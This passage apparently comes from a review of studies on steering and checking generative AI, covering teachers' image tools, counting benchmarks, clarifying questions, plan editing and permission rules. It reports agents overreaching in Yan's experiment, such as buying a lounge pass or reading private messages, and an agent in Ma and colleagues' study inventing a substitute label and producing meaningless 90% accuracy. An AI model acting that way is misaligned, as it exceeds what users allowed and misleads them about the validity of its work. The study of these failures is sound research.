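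Their requests make sense given what each tool did well. Early on, an unexpected picture can be useful and a wrong count does little harm, because the teacher may throw the picture away. By the time a worksheet goes to the class, variety no longer helps and a wrong count can mislead thirty children. No teacher tried a combined tool. The main technical difficulty in building one would be turning an image model's single grid of coloured dots into separate objects that a teacher can move.

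### Timing was not the only difference

An obvious alternative explanation for the study's main result is that the tools drew their pictures differently. The prompting and layout tools both used GPT-Image-1.5 to draw the final picture, while the object editor did not use an image model. When the specification calls for six cupcakes, the editor's program places six icons, so the number can be wrong only if the specification is wrong or the teacher makes a mistake. For quantities above ten, Wang and colleagues designed the program to draw a single icon with the number printed over it, which avoids the hardest part of the task.

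Much of the 98% may therefore have been achieved before any teacher edited a picture. Li and colleagues do not report how many of the first drafts were already correct, so their results don't show how much the teachers' editing added. The object editor also had an advantage, because Wang and colleagues built MATH2VISUAL for this kind of problem and consulted five primary school teachers about it. Two of the three researchers who ran the comparison had worked on MATH2VISUAL.

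The study can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of exact, editable objects. If the layout tool had passed its boxes to MATH2VISUAL's program instead of to GPT-Image-1.5, an approved layout with six cupcakes would have produced a picture with six cupcakes, and mid-generation control might have looked nearly perfect. If teachers had been able to edit only the pixels of a finished picture from GPT-Image-1.5, post-generation control might have looked slow and clumsy. A study that offered each drawing method at each stage could separate the two effects.

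Tests without human intervention suggest that the drawing method matters by itself. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) gave AI systems prompts designed to be extremely difficult, such as one that requires 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. On the prompts about quantity and precision, a newer image model, GPT-Image-2.5, met every requirement 13.2% of the time. The score rose to 24.3% when a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first, and to 31.6% when GPT-5.6 Sol instead wrote code to draw the picture. Better instructions seem to account for some of the improvement and exact drawing for some more. The comparison is approximate because the automatic grader excluded pictures it could not assess, and it excluded more for some systems than for others.

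The comparison between the prompting tool and the layout tool is fairer because the same image model generated both sets of pictures. The rise from 12% to 60% is good evidence that an explicit layout helps. It is weaker evidence that having a person check the layout helps, because the language model wrote the layout before the teacher saw it, and Li and colleagues do not report how many layouts the teachers corrected.

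A layout can raise accuracy without any human review. When Yue and Vance used only a text prompt to ask Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for more than ten objects, it drew the right number in 4% of pictures. When they started image generation from a blurred grid that already contained the right number of objects, it did so in 59%.

### What the picture counts include

With 24 teachers and four problems each, there were 96 problems to illustrate with each tool. The layout tool's 117 pictures must therefore include more than one attempt at some problems. The total for the prompting tool is only 90, even though teachers often prompted it repeatedly. Either the researchers left out some discarded attempts or some teachers did not finish all four problems. Li and colleagues call the pictures "generated" but do not say whether the totals include discarded attempts.

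This matters because a wrong first attempt does little harm if the teacher notices it and tries again. The share of pictures that were correct can differ from the share of problems for which a teacher ended up with a correct picture. For the layout tool, 70 correct pictures can cover at most 70 of the 96 problems, or 73%. The maximum is 11% for the prompting tool and 95% for the object editor. The order of the tools is almost certainly right, but the true gap between the layout tool and the object editor could be noticeably smaller than the gap between 60% and 98%.

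The results also cannot show which tool would get a correct picture onto a worksheet fastest, because teachers had about 12 minutes with each tool however quickly they worked.

### What the questionnaire could detect

Li and colleagues conclude that post-generation control preserves the user's agency, but none of their ten statements is about agency. They base the conclusion on what teachers said and did during the sessions. Eighteen of the 24 teachers stressed that automation was valuable only if they could still verify and correct the details that mattered. They clearly wanted to keep control over correctness, but this evidence doesn't measure how strongly they felt that their actions caused the result, or allow a numerical comparison between the tools.

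The study was also too small to show that the tools were equal on the other eight statements. Li and colleagues chose 24 teachers because they calculated that this number could detect an effect of *f* = 0.6, where *f* is a standard measure of the differences between conditions and 0.4 is conventionally considered large. Average comfort with using the pictures in class was more than a point higher for the object editor than for the prompting tool, but the test found no reliable difference. A larger study might find several more differences. The two that this study found remain statistically significant after correcting for the ten statements tested.

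All the results also come from teachers using the tools for the first time. A teacher who had used the prompting tool for a month might have learned which corrections work. Teachers could also become less careful with practice. Sixteen of them actively checked their pictures during the sessions, but they were sharing their screens with researchers, and a teacher preparing the next day's lesson late in the evening might check less.

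### How well image models count in late 2026

Li and colleagues chose the best image model available when they built their tools. OpenAI has since released at least three successors. OpenAI says the September version follows editing instructions more reliably over several turns (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026), and the November version allows more precise edits that keep a picture's details consistent (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). Both improvements address complaints the teachers made about the prompting tool.

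Current models are fairly good at drawing very small numbers of objects. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists scores on the counting part of GenEval, a standard test that asks for no more than four objects. SDXL, a model from 2023, scores 39%, GPT-Image-1 scores 85%, and Qwen-Image scores 89%, or 93% when software expands the prompt first.

Harder tests produce much lower scores. In *MathGen*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-Image-1.5, the model in the teachers' tools, got 56% of 50 counting prompts right, the best result of any model they tested. They also wrote plain and realistic versions of 70 problems from several areas of mathematics, and the model's accuracy fell from 38.6% on the plain versions to 18.6% on the realistic ones. These results may help explain why the model did so badly for the teachers. A picture for a word problem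 usually has to show several groups of objects in an everyday scene, and a mistake in any group makes the whole picture wrong.

Accuracy drops sharply above about ten objects. When Yue and Vance asked five freely downloadable models for between 12 and 30 objects, the models drew the exact number in 0% to 21% of pictures. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) found the same decline across nine systems and requests for up to 100 objects, although some of its pictures date from early 2025. Of the three arrangements named in the prompts, regular grids gave the most accurate numbers, another sign that structure helps.

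Newer models do better on difficult requests but still fail most of them. On Hu and colleagues' quantity and precision prompts, OpenAI's score rose from 5.6% for GPT-Image-1.5 to 13.2% for GPT-Image-2.5, and Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 17.1%. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that drew its pictures by writing code, reached 40.8%. Hu and colleagues warn that these scores do not describe performance on easy prompts, so they are weak evidence of how well the models would draw four balloons and two more.

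The 12% figure therefore comes from one superseded model on one kind of task, so it is a poor estimate of how often prompting fails today. If the study were repeated, the prompting and layout tools would probably produce many more correct pictures when the numbers are small, and the object editor would have a smaller lead. That lead should last longer for problems with larger numbers. Even if models counted better, the object editor might still be more predictable, because predictability depends on whether an edit leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

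A teacher also can't simply hand the counting to another AI model. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic counts with human ones on pictures of everyday objects. GPT-5.5 counted the leaflets correctly in only about 60% of the clover pictures that people had judged countable. But the method of checking makes a large difference. Hu and colleagues found that a model's direct answers agreed with people's on 68.4% of 117 difficult questions. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the model first marked the relevant objects on the picture, for example by drawing a box around each one, and a simple program then worked out the answer from the marks.

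## Experiments on steering before generation

The most familiar way to steer a system before generation is free prompting, in which a person types a request in their own words and rewords it if the result disappoints. Some systems ask clarifying questions, and others show their assumptions and let the person edit them. A person can also set standing rules for what the system may do, what it may never do, and when it must ask.

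With free prompting, users have to work out what information the system lacks, and only 12% of the teachers' pictures made this way had the right number of objects. *DesignerlyLoop* (2025) describes designers who used a GPT chatbot to develop a design concept and spent 40–60% of the session asking follow-up questions, such as "why this material?", to uncover the assumptions behind its output. Many people also start without a complete goal. *Conversations in Space* (2026) cites several studies in which users formed and refined their intentions while prompting.

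### How much clarifying questions improve correctness

To measure how much clarifying questions help, researchers usually remove a detail from a complete set of instructions and let the system ask a simulated user for it. The simulated user is a language model that has the full instructions. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with tasks for AI agents, programs that carry out work through a series of actions such as searching files or running code. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On 100 tasks that involved many software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task with full instructions, 47% when details were missing, and 78% when details were missing but it could ask the simulated user.

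The fall from 100% to 47% doesn't show how often ordinary requests fail, because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that their reference models could solve, and half of the shortened versions were ones that agents had failed in every trial. The recovery to 78% is more informative, but it varied by task. On simulated office tasks, five models gained four to seven percentage points from asking. On code repairs, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing.

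Questions made a larger difference when the original request left out more. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000, into benchmark tasks for coding models. A model could ask a simulated client any number of questions, then had to build the software without further help. The table shows how often the software passed every test.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements from the start |
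|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The rest remained partly because models stopped asking too soon. Across nine models, the average conversation ended with only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements fully disclosed.

A real client would probably be less helpful than the simulated one, which had the complete requirements in writing. A second model also reviewed each of the simulated client's draft answers before the coding model received it. The second model sent back 561 of 4,418 drafts, about 300 of which were wrong.

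### How late an answer can arrive

Asking early should matter most when the answer affects everything that follows. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting the missing information at fixed points in an agent's run, whether or not the agent had asked for it. The tasks were the same kind of tool-using task that Opus 4.5 attempted, and the table gives the share solved in at least one of three attempts. "Goal" means what to produce, and "input" means which data or files to use.

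| Missing detail | Never supplied | 10% of the way through | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

An agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through its task did almost as well as one that had it from the start. An agent that learned it 30% of the way through lost about three-quarters of the benefit of knowing the goal. The council officer's ambiguous use of the word "cost" left the goal unclear in the same way.

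Gulati and colleagues also conclude that missing inputs can be supplied as late as about halfway through, but the evidence is weak. Supplying the input 30% or 50% of the way through raised success by only three points over never supplying it. Each row covers at most 28 combinations of task and model, so a difference that small could easily be chance. Missing rules followed another pattern in code repairs, where agents that learned a rule 90% of the way through still solved 68% of tasks, compared with 56% for agents that never learned it.

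Models that can ask questions at any time do not necessarily ask them at a good time. In 300 sessions that allowed this, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, with the first coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, typically halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

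More recent models still struggled to ask questions while working. When the two coding models in *SWE-Clar* could alternate between questioning the client and writing code, their success rates fell from 49% to 26% and from 39% to 13%. The researchers suspect that the models confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers.

The kind of detail that is missing also affects whether anyone will notice the failure. In *AM-Bench* (2026), unclear goals cut the share of tasks that agents completed by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints, such as a spending limit, cut completion by only two points but compliance with the constraints by 73. People can see when an agent fails to finish a task, but they may not notice when it finishes and breaks an unstated rule. Asking about constraints may therefore be more valuable than it appears from the completion rate.

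### Needless questions

A useful question must be relevant to success and answerable by the user, as *Asking What Matters* (2026) points out for software tasks. If a system asked the council officer which typeface to use, the officer could answer, but the report would be no more accurate. The officer might not know which database table held the spending figures, even though that answer would matter.

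Longer lists of clarifying questions contain more useful questions, but also more unhelpful ones. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examined requests for information from databases. With a limit of two questions, most were about real ambiguities. With a limit of ten, an average of 4.8 were about real ambiguities, 2.9 were about things that hardly mattered, and 1.8 were questions the user could not answer.

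Telling a model to ask when necessary may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models given only this instruction either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. On the tool-using tasks in Pu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of attempts, compared with 73% for Sonnet, and asked more questions each time.

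Discouraging questions has a drawback too. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help or that the user was a busy executive. Over 300 attempts, the number of questions fell from 266 with the attentive user to 124 with the executive, and the average share of each task completed correctly fell from 65% to 56%. Whether fewer questions are worth the loss in correctness depends on how much an interruption burdens the user, which can't be measured with a simulated user.

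### Questions can make people check less

Answering questions can also change how carefully a person reads the result. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. The requirements stayed on the screen throughout. Half the participants received recommendations straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves.

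Two of each participant's three recommendations broke a stated requirement. For example, one was for a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week. All three recommendations matched the preferences the participant had just given.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
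| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were more satisfied but did not report greater trust in the assistant. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that completing an exchange makes people feel that the assistant has understood them, even about things they never discussed.

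Better tailoring probably explains part of the difference. The assistant picked options at random for people it had not questioned, which gave them more to dislike and more reason to ask for changes. The same was true of the parts of the decision that no question had covered. Participants correctly named the mistake in 38% of flawed recommendations when they had not been questioned and 30% when they had, a difference that could be due to chance.

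Questions can be worthwhile even if the whole effect is over-reliance. At these acceptance rates, the same number of mistakes would get through if questions reduced the share of flawed recommendations by a quarter. In the freelance software tests, questions reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's failures from 94% to 51%, a fall of nearly half. The questions about locks could not have reduced the number of flawed recommendations, because Zheng and colleagues had fixed it in advance.

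### Editing what the system has assumed

If a system only asks questions, the user can respond only to what it asks. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) presents the Proactive Co-Creator, a Google DeepMind system that also displays its assumptions before it makes an image, a story or a video.

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a cat hosting a party for a bunny. The system draws a diagram with solid borders around things the user mentioned, such as the cat and the bunny, and dashed borders around things the model added, such as a patio. A line labelled "hosting" connects the cat to the party. The user can delete the patio, change the relationship, or select the cat and choose a breed. Another panel lists choices that affect the whole work, such as the lighting of an image or the pace of a video.

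The system also asks three multiple-choice questions at a time, each with a "You Decide" button that leaves the choice to the model. A separate setting controls how much the model adds to the diagram, from nothing beyond what the user mentioned to at least three things of its own. The system then combines the user's edits and answers into a new prompt, which the user can compare with the original and edit again. Editing the diagram counts as pre-generation control because it changes the request, even though the diagram looks like a plan.

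Wang and Pushkarna base their case for the design on anchoring, in which the first example people see pulls their later judgements towards it. A short prompt leaves many choices open, and an ordinary image generator makes all of them without telling the user. The user then sees a polished picture and edits the model's idea, when they might have preferred a completely different one. If users settle the main choices before any picture exists, their own intention should become the anchor.

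However, the diagram and the multiple-choice options also come from the model, so they may act as anchors themselves. One participant in Wang and Pushkarna's study chose between options at every step and by the end no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted.

The study had only eight participants, all from Wang and Pushkarna's institution, and five worked in AI research or engineering. After a demonstration, they used the system for 30 minutes on a project of their choice. They then rated its effect on a scale from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change.

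| Feeling | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 4.09 |
| Control over the process | 3.89 |
| Ownership | 3.22 |
| Authorship (willingness to take public credit) | 2.75 |

On average, participants felt more in control but felt slightly less ownership of the result. Half rated their ownership 4 or higher, while some of the others felt almost none. One participant said they never feel ownership of AI output, and mentioned that a logo in one picture had reminded them of the artists whose work was used to train the model.

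These ratings are weak evidence that the design increases agency. The study had no control group, and participants compared the system with their usual tools from memory. They may also have rated it generously because it was a colleague's project. Wang and Pushkarna present the results as a source of hypotheses for larger studies. They did not measure anchoring, so the main argument for the design remains untested. The clarifying questions were the only feature that all eight participants rated as giving them more agency than their usual tools.

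### An early experiment with headlines

In an older experiment, giving people more control did not make them feel more in control. *Harnessing the Power of LLMs* (Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, run in July 2022, in which 40 people with experience in journalism, editing or writing produced headlines for 20 news articles, each using one of four methods. Twenty evaluators then ranked the results, along with the published headline and one by the model alone (a version of GPT-3.5), from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

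| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Published headline | 3.2 |
| Model alone | 3.2 |
| Choose keywords, then pick one of three AI headlines | 3.4 |
| Choose keywords, pick a headline, then edit it | 3.4 |
| Pick one of three AI headlines | 3.7 |
| Write without AI | 3.8 |

Choosing keywords before generation improved the headlines, whereas editing the headlines afterwards took extra time and made no measurable difference to quality. The model's unaided headlines were already about as good as the published ones written by professionals, so editors had little to fix. Most edits were small, such as changing "expulsion" to "penalties". The model's rank is less certain than the others because it is based on only one headline per article.

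Nine of the ten people who could edit did so, but that group did not report reliably more control than the others. Ding and colleagues partly attribute this to their question, which asked whether participants could influence the final headlines. Anyone who picks one headline from three can truthfully say yes. The groups were also small, and each participant used only one method, so they could not compare methods.

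The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It used a model more than four years old and added each kind of control to the previous ones, so it never tested editing without keywords. Its finding about keywords has held up better than its finding about editing, because later work on clarifying questions also suggests that a little guidance before generation can be worth the effort.

### Rules in advance or approval during a run

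Standing rules should spare people from making the same decision repeatedly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether they also protect people from an agent that does more than they asked. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

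One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model selected which actions needed the person's approval, and these included all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Rules in advance |
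|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Rules gave the weakest protection against overreach. After adjustment for differences between actions, the rules group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action and 14.5 points less than the group with the model. Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of interruptions, but the total time saved was too small to be reliable over a single day.

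The protection was weak mainly because participants rarely used the rules to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up, and then they usually approved it. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The "never" rules blocked 31 cases automatically, but participants chose "never" only 16 times.

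It is less clear why people who had written rules approved more. Part of the difference arose because only people who had not chosen "never" for private information saw a request to read private messages. Setting rules may also have made people feel that they had already taken precautions, much as answering questions seems to have made people read recommendations less carefully, but Yan did not test that explanation. Assignment was also not fully random, because Yan put all the later recruits in the rules group to bring its size closer to the others.

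"Overreach" in this experiment means going beyond the assigned task, whether or not the user would dislike it. All 31 people in the rules group who received a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many travellers would welcome such a call. But the rules group also approved less welcome actions more often than the group that had to approve each action. It agreed to 74% of requests to read private messages, compared with 35% in the other group.

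Rules would also be harder to enforce outside an experiment. Yan had decided in advance which rule applied to each action, but a real system has to infer this from descriptions of the software tools an agent can use. When Yan tested a language model on this task with simulated "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% that it should have allowed.

### When people do not yet know what they want

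All of these methods are less useful to people who don't know what they want until they see a draft. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the resulting failures "Fantasia interactions", after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water and it floods the room. They argue that people often start with a vague idea and make it concrete by working on the task. A system that treats the first prompt as a complete instruction skips that process. The user may then spend longer on revisions, or may be pleased with a result they would have rejected after more thought, which Jo and colleagues call false satisfaction.

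The same problem affects clarifying questions, because most systems that ask them assume the user has a fixed goal and has left something out. A user who has not decided on the tone of an essay cannot say what tone they want. Jo and colleagues tried two models trained to work with users in this way. One often delivered polished work before the user had made the main decisions, and the other tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help. The researchers looked at a handful of scenarios and did not measure how common either failure is.

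Jo and colleagues also list anchoring among the dangers of an early draft, so this objection does not simply favour drafting first. They propose matching the help to the stage the user has reached. A system might ask about the main idea while that idea is still vague, and write a full draft only once the user has an outline. They acknowledge that the system would have to guess the stage, and that asking for more information to improve the guess would try the user's patience.

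Questions may also help people form a goal, if the questions offer something to react to. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a personal essay with a "unique" tone but cannot describe it. After reading one version that is too emotional and another that is too distant, the user realises that they want to reveal something personal in a restrained way. Kim and colleagues trained models to offer contrasting versions while the user's goal is vague and to settle on one as the goal becomes clear.

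They trained and tested the models with simulated users whose goals became more specific during the conversation, such as from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat". Tests of untrained models showed why the form of a question matters. An instruction to help users discover their goals lowered one model's score on a drawing task from 45.6% to 40.0% of the possible discoveries, because the model mainly asked questions the simulated users could not answer. The same instruction raised another model's score on creative writing from 35.2% to 39.0%, because that model offered concrete options.

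The simulation is partly circular, because Kim and colleagues designed the simulated users to be unable to answer open questions about preferences they had not yet discovered. Their experiment with 75 people is better evidence. People who wrote with the trained models were more satisfied and finished sooner than those who used other models. One of Wang and Pushkarna's participants described a similar benefit, saying the clarifying steps had shown them "the things I didn't think through".

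Neither result fully answers Jo and colleagues, because a quickly satisfied user might be experiencing the false satisfaction they describe. Kim and colleagues also assume that an assistant can only bring out preferences a user is already inclined to have. If its options can also create new preferences, people may end up with a clear goal that came largely from the model. An experiment could test for this by giving people different first options and checking whether their final choices differ in the same way.

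## Experiments on checking plans and other intermediate structures

Correcting a plan can stop a mistake before the system builds on it, but only if the mistake is visible in the plan, the person recognises it, and the later steps follow the corrected plan. In an experiment on everyday tasks, each of these conditions failed at least once.

### Six everyday tasks with an editable plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an AI agent for six tasks, including paying a credit card bill and booking flights. The agent wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into a single action in a simulated environment.

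Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while others had to accept it. Separately, some participants supervised the execution and others let the agent run. Supervisors could approve each action, ask the agent to try again, or choose an action themselves. Each of the four combinations had 60 to 64 participants. The table shows how often the task ended in a correct result.

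| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Supervised execution only | Edited plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
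| **Average** | | **54%** | **53%** | **47%** | **56%** |

The averages do not differ reliably. People who did both jobs got the best results, but these were only two percentage points better than those of people who did neither. The results for individual tasks are more informative, because involvement helped on some and hurt on others.

The currency task required two transactions, and the plan put both in one step. Since the agent performs one action per step, it always left a transaction out. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but few of them got both transactions completed, even though a tutorial had explained the one-action rule. Supervising the execution alone didn't help, because it was then too late to add a step.

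In the alarm task, the user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 in the evening. The original plan was already correct, so a reviewer could only leave it unchanged or make it worse. Editing lowered the plan's average quality from 5.0 to 4.3 or 4.8 on a five-point scale, depending on the group, and task success also fell.

The plan for the Japan trip was also correct, but the agent often selected an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Checking the plan could not catch this mistake, because the agent made it later, during execution. People who supervised the execution could catch it and succeeded much more often, although more than three-quarters of them still failed.

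Even when its plan had received the top score, the agent failed in 235 of 717 attempts. In about half of these failures, it chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action at some step.

These results may slightly flatter plan editing, because He and colleagues excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans each.

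### Why people missed the flaws

Editing a plan did not make people better at judging it. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan with the top score or distrusted one with a lower score. All four groups were calibrated about 50% of the time. Half of the original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan would also have scored about 50%.

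Averaged over the tasks, participants who could not edit the plans trusted about 87% of the flawed plans and the same share of the correct ones. Some of that trust was reasonable, because the agent usually paid the credit card bill despite a flawed plan. But at least 80% of these participants also trusted the currency plan, which failed every time.

People who could edit the plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident about the plans. One participant found planning difficult and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

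The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old, so its success rates are weak evidence of how current agents would perform. A newer agent would probably carry out a correct plan more reliably, which would make a good correction more valuable. It would also write fewer flawed plans, so reviewers would have less to fix and would be more likely to make a correct plan worse.

Newer models still make mistakes that look convincing. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals 30 minutes to build a prototype with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prototype had to predict which employees would leave a company, but the instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left. When the researchers simply gave the agent the task, it made up a substitute for the missing information from some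 of the columns. It then "predicted" the substitute from the same columns, so its accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless.

Eleven of the 20 participants submitted work with this error. People who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the problem down and questioned the agent's assumptions, but finished less. Trust in the agent was associated with greater confidence and satisfaction, but not with better work. The sample was small, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses.

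A plan might not have exposed the error. "Create a label for employees who left, then train a model to predict it" sounds sensible. A reviewer could see the problem only if the plan named the columns used in each step, and would also need to know why using the same columns in both steps was wrong.

### Questions that make people examine a plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested ways to get people to think about an AI's plan before they accept it. The experiment used 214 people and five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the AI's plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, and the draft written from each of those plans repeated the error.

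All four groups first looked at the plan and draft. One group then had to say what the AI had assumed in one of its steps. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then judged the work again.

The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed outputs, and the group that imagined changes accepted the most. Only these two groups differed reliably in over-reliance. Neither differed reliably from the people who just clicked the button, so the experiment is weak evidence that either exercise is better than none. Participants nevertheless considered imagining changes more helpful than looking for assumptions.

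The accuracy results are harder to interpret because the two published analyses conflict. In the raw results, the group that looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the same group had the lowest odds of giving accurate feedback, less than half those of the group that clicked the button. The adjusted analysis also reversed the difference between tasks with and without errors. A mistake in coding the outcome could produce this reversal, but the paper does not mention one.

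The experiment also doesn't show whether checking a plan works better than checking a finished draft, because participants saw both before they answered any questions.

### Editable assumptions in data analysis

In an earlier study, *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) tried to make an AI's assumptions easier to find and change. They built three tools on GPT-4 Turbo and had 18 experienced analysts use each one for two tasks.

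One tool worked in phases. It listed its assumptions about each relevant column of the data, then a plan for the entire analysis, then the code, and the analyst could edit all three. Another worked step by step, showing the assumptions and code for one small goal before moving on to the next. The third was an ordinary chat tool that displayed its assumptions but didn't let the analyst edit them, so corrections had to go into a follow-up message.

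Kazemitabaar and colleagues chose tasks that the AI always got wrong without help. In one task, the AI had to find the five highest-rated Nivea products, but it overlooked the brand's several sub-brands and did not clean the ratings before comparing them.

The analysts felt more in control with both editable tools than with the chat tool, and found it easier to check the work and correct mistakes. But the number of tasks they completed and the time they took did not differ reliably between tools. In 31 of 108 attempts, they said they had finished while an error remained: 13 with the chat tool, 10 with the phase-by-phase tool and 8 with the step-by-step tool. This difference was not reliable either, although 36 attempts per tool were too few to rule out a useful improvement.

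The completion rates are particularly uninformative because whenever an analyst stopped too soon, the researcher pointed out the remaining error and let them continue. Analysts eventually completed 101 of the 108 attempts, but they might have submitted many wrong answers working alone. The study also could not measure how often people spoil correct work, because the AI never started with a correct answer.

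The editable assumptions may not be the only reason analysts felt more in control. Both new tools also let analysts edit the code and ask side questions about it, which the chat tool did not. Many analysts were frustrated that they could not edit the chat tool's code directly.

Participants' comments help explain why editable assumptions did not improve the results more. Some said the assumptions or plan did not specify how the AI would handle or calculate something, so they had to generate the code to find out. The code also sometimes did not follow an edited assumption. Teachers had a similar problem when an image model left out objects from a layout they had approved.

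Changing an early assumption could also erase later corrections, because the tools regenerated everything that followed. Some analysts avoided early edits for this reason. One wanted the tool to highlight the parts that a change had made invalid and leave the rest alone.

Analysts didn't always welcome more detail, either. They felt more overwhelmed by the phase-by-phase tool than by the chat tool. Several liked the smaller pieces of the step-by-step tool, but some of them wanted to know what came next.

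### Confirming tests before reading code

In programming, a test can serve as a small, precise piece of a plan by giving an input and the output the program should produce. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. The request fits both readings, and a single test with the expected output shows which one the user means.

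TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two universities, finds such tests automatically. It generates several candidate programs and a set of tests, runs every test on every program, and looks for tests that some programs pass and others fail. It scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller of these two groups by the size of the larger. If two programs fail a test and one passes, the score is 1/2. If all three pass, the score is 0, because the user's answer would not help to choose between them. The user says whether the highest-scoring test is right, and the system discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

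In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried this with 15 programmers, nine of them academics. Each of three short benchmark tasks came with five programs. Four were faulty programs written by GPT-3.5, and the fifth was a correct one based on the benchmark's solution. The programmers had to decide whether any was correct and, if so, which. They did one task without tests, one after saying whether two tests were right, and one after supplying the outputs of two tests themselves.

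| | No tests | Confirm tests | Supply outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

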